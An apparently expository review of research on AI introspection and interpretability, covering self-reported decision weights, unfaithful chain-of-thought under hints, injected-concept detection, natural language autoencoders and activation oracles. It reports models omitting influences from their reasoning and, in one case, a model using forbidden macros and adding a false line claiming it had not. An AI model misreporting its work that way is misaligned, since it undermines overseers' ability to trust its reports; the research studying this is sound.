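A fairer test gives the model a rule that nobody could guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with decision weights:

1. They invented 100 tasks in which a character chooses between two options with five attributes each. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in size, ceiling height and so on. A random number from −100 to 100 set the weight of each attribute.
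2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The examples showed which option the character chose but never the weights.
3. They gave the models 50 new choices per character and estimated from the answers which weights the models had actually learned, much as in conjoint analysis.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state only how heavily they weighted each attribute.

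They then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves exchanged. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had never trained. These are the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
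| Learned weights and the original model's guesses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and reports, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights and reports, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

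The models did not work out the trained weights from common sense, since the original models' guesses were nearly worthless. They also did not infer the weights from choices they could see, because they made none in the conversations where they reported the weights. But a model might silently compute what it would choose between some imagined flats and infer the weights from that. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could, but acknowledged that such a model might simply compute its answer internally and extract the part it was asked about. Inferring five weights this way would take several imagined choices, which seems harder, but the experiment does not rule it out.

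Plunkett and colleagues raise another possibility, that training on the choices also created a tendency to state matching weights, without any "looking inward". They take no position on whether the models introspect. A researcher could help test this by finding the internal value that stores the weight of ceiling height and changing it. If the choices and the report depend on the same state, both should shift. If only the choices shifted, the report would have a separate source. Evans draws a similar distinction between one state underlying ten sentences and ten separate states.

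Common sense is harder to rule out for the new characters. A model asked which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer may draw on general beliefs about people both when it chooses and when it reports its weights. The improvement after training still suggests that developers can teach models to report weights more accurately in decisions where they don't know the right answer. It is unknown whether this extends to processes other than weighing attributes.

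### Causes missing from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually test this reasoning by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to answer A to the next question, but their written reasons did not mention the pattern.

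In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used hints to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had influenced them, and acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

How often models acknowledge a hint depends on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword search in which 87.5% of the hidden reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user did. Both figures may overstate how honest models are about what caused their answers, because the search would count a model that mentions the hint, claims to ignore it and follows it anyway.

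Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the model would have reached the same answer without a helpful hint, it can leave the hint out of its explanation without omitting a cause. To interpret the second figure, we therefore need to know how often the helpful hints changed the answer.

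Newer models also fail to mention causes of their answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Without further instructions, the model always gave one. When the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers warn that this behaviour is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

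Omitting a cause is different from giving a false account. A model that follows a hint but justifies its answer with facts about biology has omitted the hint, though those facts may also have contributed to the answer. An account is false if it includes a step the model did not take or denies an influence that was there, as the people choosing stockings did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, used one, and added a line to its program declaring that it had not.

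Removing the hint reveals an omission, but a researcher has to change a written step to expose it as false. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a written step, the model did not derive the answer from that text. It might still have carried out the same step internally, in which case the text would accurately describe the step but play no part in producing the answer.

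In *Reasoning Theater*, the interpretability company Goodfire found that models often keep writing reasoning after a probe can already read their final answer from the activations. How often this happened varied with the difficulty of the task. Stopping the model once the probe could read the answer saved up to 68% of the text with little loss of accuracy. The text written after that point is unlikely to be how the model found its answer, although it could have served as a check.

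### Reports of a planted thought

Researchers can also change a model's internal state and see whether the model reports the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this influence must not pass through the model's earlier output. A model that inferred its state from its own repeated references to the sea would fail the third condition. Finally, the model must have registered the state internally in some way before reporting it, so merely producing a word related to the state is not enough.

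Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then injected the concept into another conversation by adding the resulting vector to the model's activations. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. This yes-or-no question addresses the last condition, because a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes".

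At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept before writing the word, and named it correctly, in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injecting the same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they did not simply push it towards agreement. In some failures, the model denied noticing anything, but the concept still appeared in its wording. After an injection of "ocean", for instance, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

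A model's report of an injection is therefore much stronger evidence than its failure to report one. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. If half of all trials include an injection, a report makes an injection at least 87% likely, even with a 3% false-alarm rate. Without a report, the chance of an injection is still about 44%.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong about a cause. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and the model then described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model described the word as intended. It evidently used those activations to judge whether the word was intended, but its second answer was wrong because Lindsey had inserted the word.

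Later studies tested how far this ability extends:

- *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect an injection that happened earlier. The researchers switched the injection off before the model wrote anything, so it could not push the words of the answer directly.
- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a mechanism in open models. Some features carry evidence of the injection and suppress others that promote the default answer, "no". Removing the directions associated with refusal raised detection by 53%, and adding a trained vector raised it by 75%, without meaningfully more false alarms.
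- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separates noticing an injection from naming the concept. As its title suggests, it argues that noticing does not depend on the content of the injected thought.

If models can notice a disturbance without knowing what it is, some of the concepts they name may be guesses. Lindsey suspected this when he injected vectors with no known meaning and the model named concepts such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Each of these tests also involves only a single added state. Even if a network could correctly report the value of one of its units, that report would not show what the unit computes or how later units use it.

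### Turning activations into words

Researchers can train a second model to describe a model's activations instead of asking the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders for this purpose. Each consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. The reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

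This objective does not require the descriptions to be true. If the writer used "mouse" whenever the activation represented a rabbit, and the reader learned to translate "mouse" back, the reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage such codes by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the writer for departing from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, which is good evidence against an arbitrary code.

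*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a plain English description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle of writing and reading descriptions worked, not that the descriptions were good.

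The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has just read, and further training did not reduce them. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recur at several positions in the text are more often true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so they could not measure the reliability of claims about what the model is doing with it, which are the ones that matter for identifying an operative rule.

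Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a judge that rewarded accurate statements. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they restricted it to a short final phase. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the improved accuracy about the text does not show that the descriptions capture the computation more accurately.

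Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about an activation, have similar problems. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an informal test in which an oracle flagged two of three factual errors in a model's answer, and asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle scored 0.55 at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B, where guessing scores 0.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction.

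*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the errors to training on questions that often cannot be answered from the activations, which may reward guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle expresses in words can fail to reflect the uncertainty in its activations, so it is not a dependable warning of error.

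It is also unclear how much information these descriptions add beyond the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks they provided nothing a model could not get from the input. Bazzani and Mossing found tasks on which the descriptions did help. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its activations than from the writer's essay. However, that is information about the writer, not about how Qwen makes a decision.

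Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal the cause of an answer. They showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. In some cases Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, so the mark caused the error. In others it gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. A judge read a description of the activation at the last mark and had to decide which kind of case it came from. The judge's performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it.

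One explanation is that the activations contain little of the relevant information. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly with an AI agent that looks for odd behaviour in models and edits the prompts to find its causes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function because its parameters were named *max* and *min*. Other agents then had to judge whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

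The P network suggests why. On the input (1, 1), both of its middle units are on, and the second is blocking the output. A complete and correct description of their activations would include only that both are on. Whether the second unit is blocking the output depends on what would happen if it were off, so we have to switch it off or examine the weights that come after it.

### Checking a description by intervention

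Šekrst and Geld take their standard from the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Unlike a good reconstruction, the result of this test could have contradicted the explanation.

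Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran comparable tests on their descriptions. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description of the model's activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with a word such as "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

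This supports the claim that the model had planned its rhyme, but the edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Their test with odd and even numbers is less open to this objection. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not specify odd numbers. A random vector had less effect.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the changed state influences the choice but question whether it is a belief about the reward. The added vector could act like a new sentence in the prompt, or the state could be a tendency towards a certain output. All three explanations predict the same response to the edit. To tell them apart, a researcher would need cases where the explanations predict different answers, such as asking the model what the formula rewards without asking for a number.

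### Hypotheses, weights and procedures

Self-reports and descriptions of activations have been most useful as sources of hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. On a prompt that mentioned vodka, descriptions of the model's activations referred to the user as a Russian speaker even before that word appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. The training data provided the evidence for their conclusion, but they might not have searched it without the descriptions.

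A reported weight supports a more definite claim, because an auditor can check it against the model's choices. Even after training, the reports in Plunkett's experiment left almost half of the variation unexplained, so an auditor should not trust any single weight without testing it. If the reported weight for ceiling height is very small, the auditor can vary only the ceiling height and count how often the model's choice changes.

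Confirming a procedure that a model reports requires evidence from inside the model. Suppose a model says that it adds up the weighted features of each flat and then compares the totals. Its choices cannot confirm this, because comparing the flats feature by feature with the same weights would produce the same choices. A researcher can use the report as a guide and look for an internal total for the first flat that does not depend on the second. She could then swap in the total from another pair of flats and check whether the choice changes as it should if the report is correct. She would still have to justify the alignment map she used to find the total, and the report would not help her do that.
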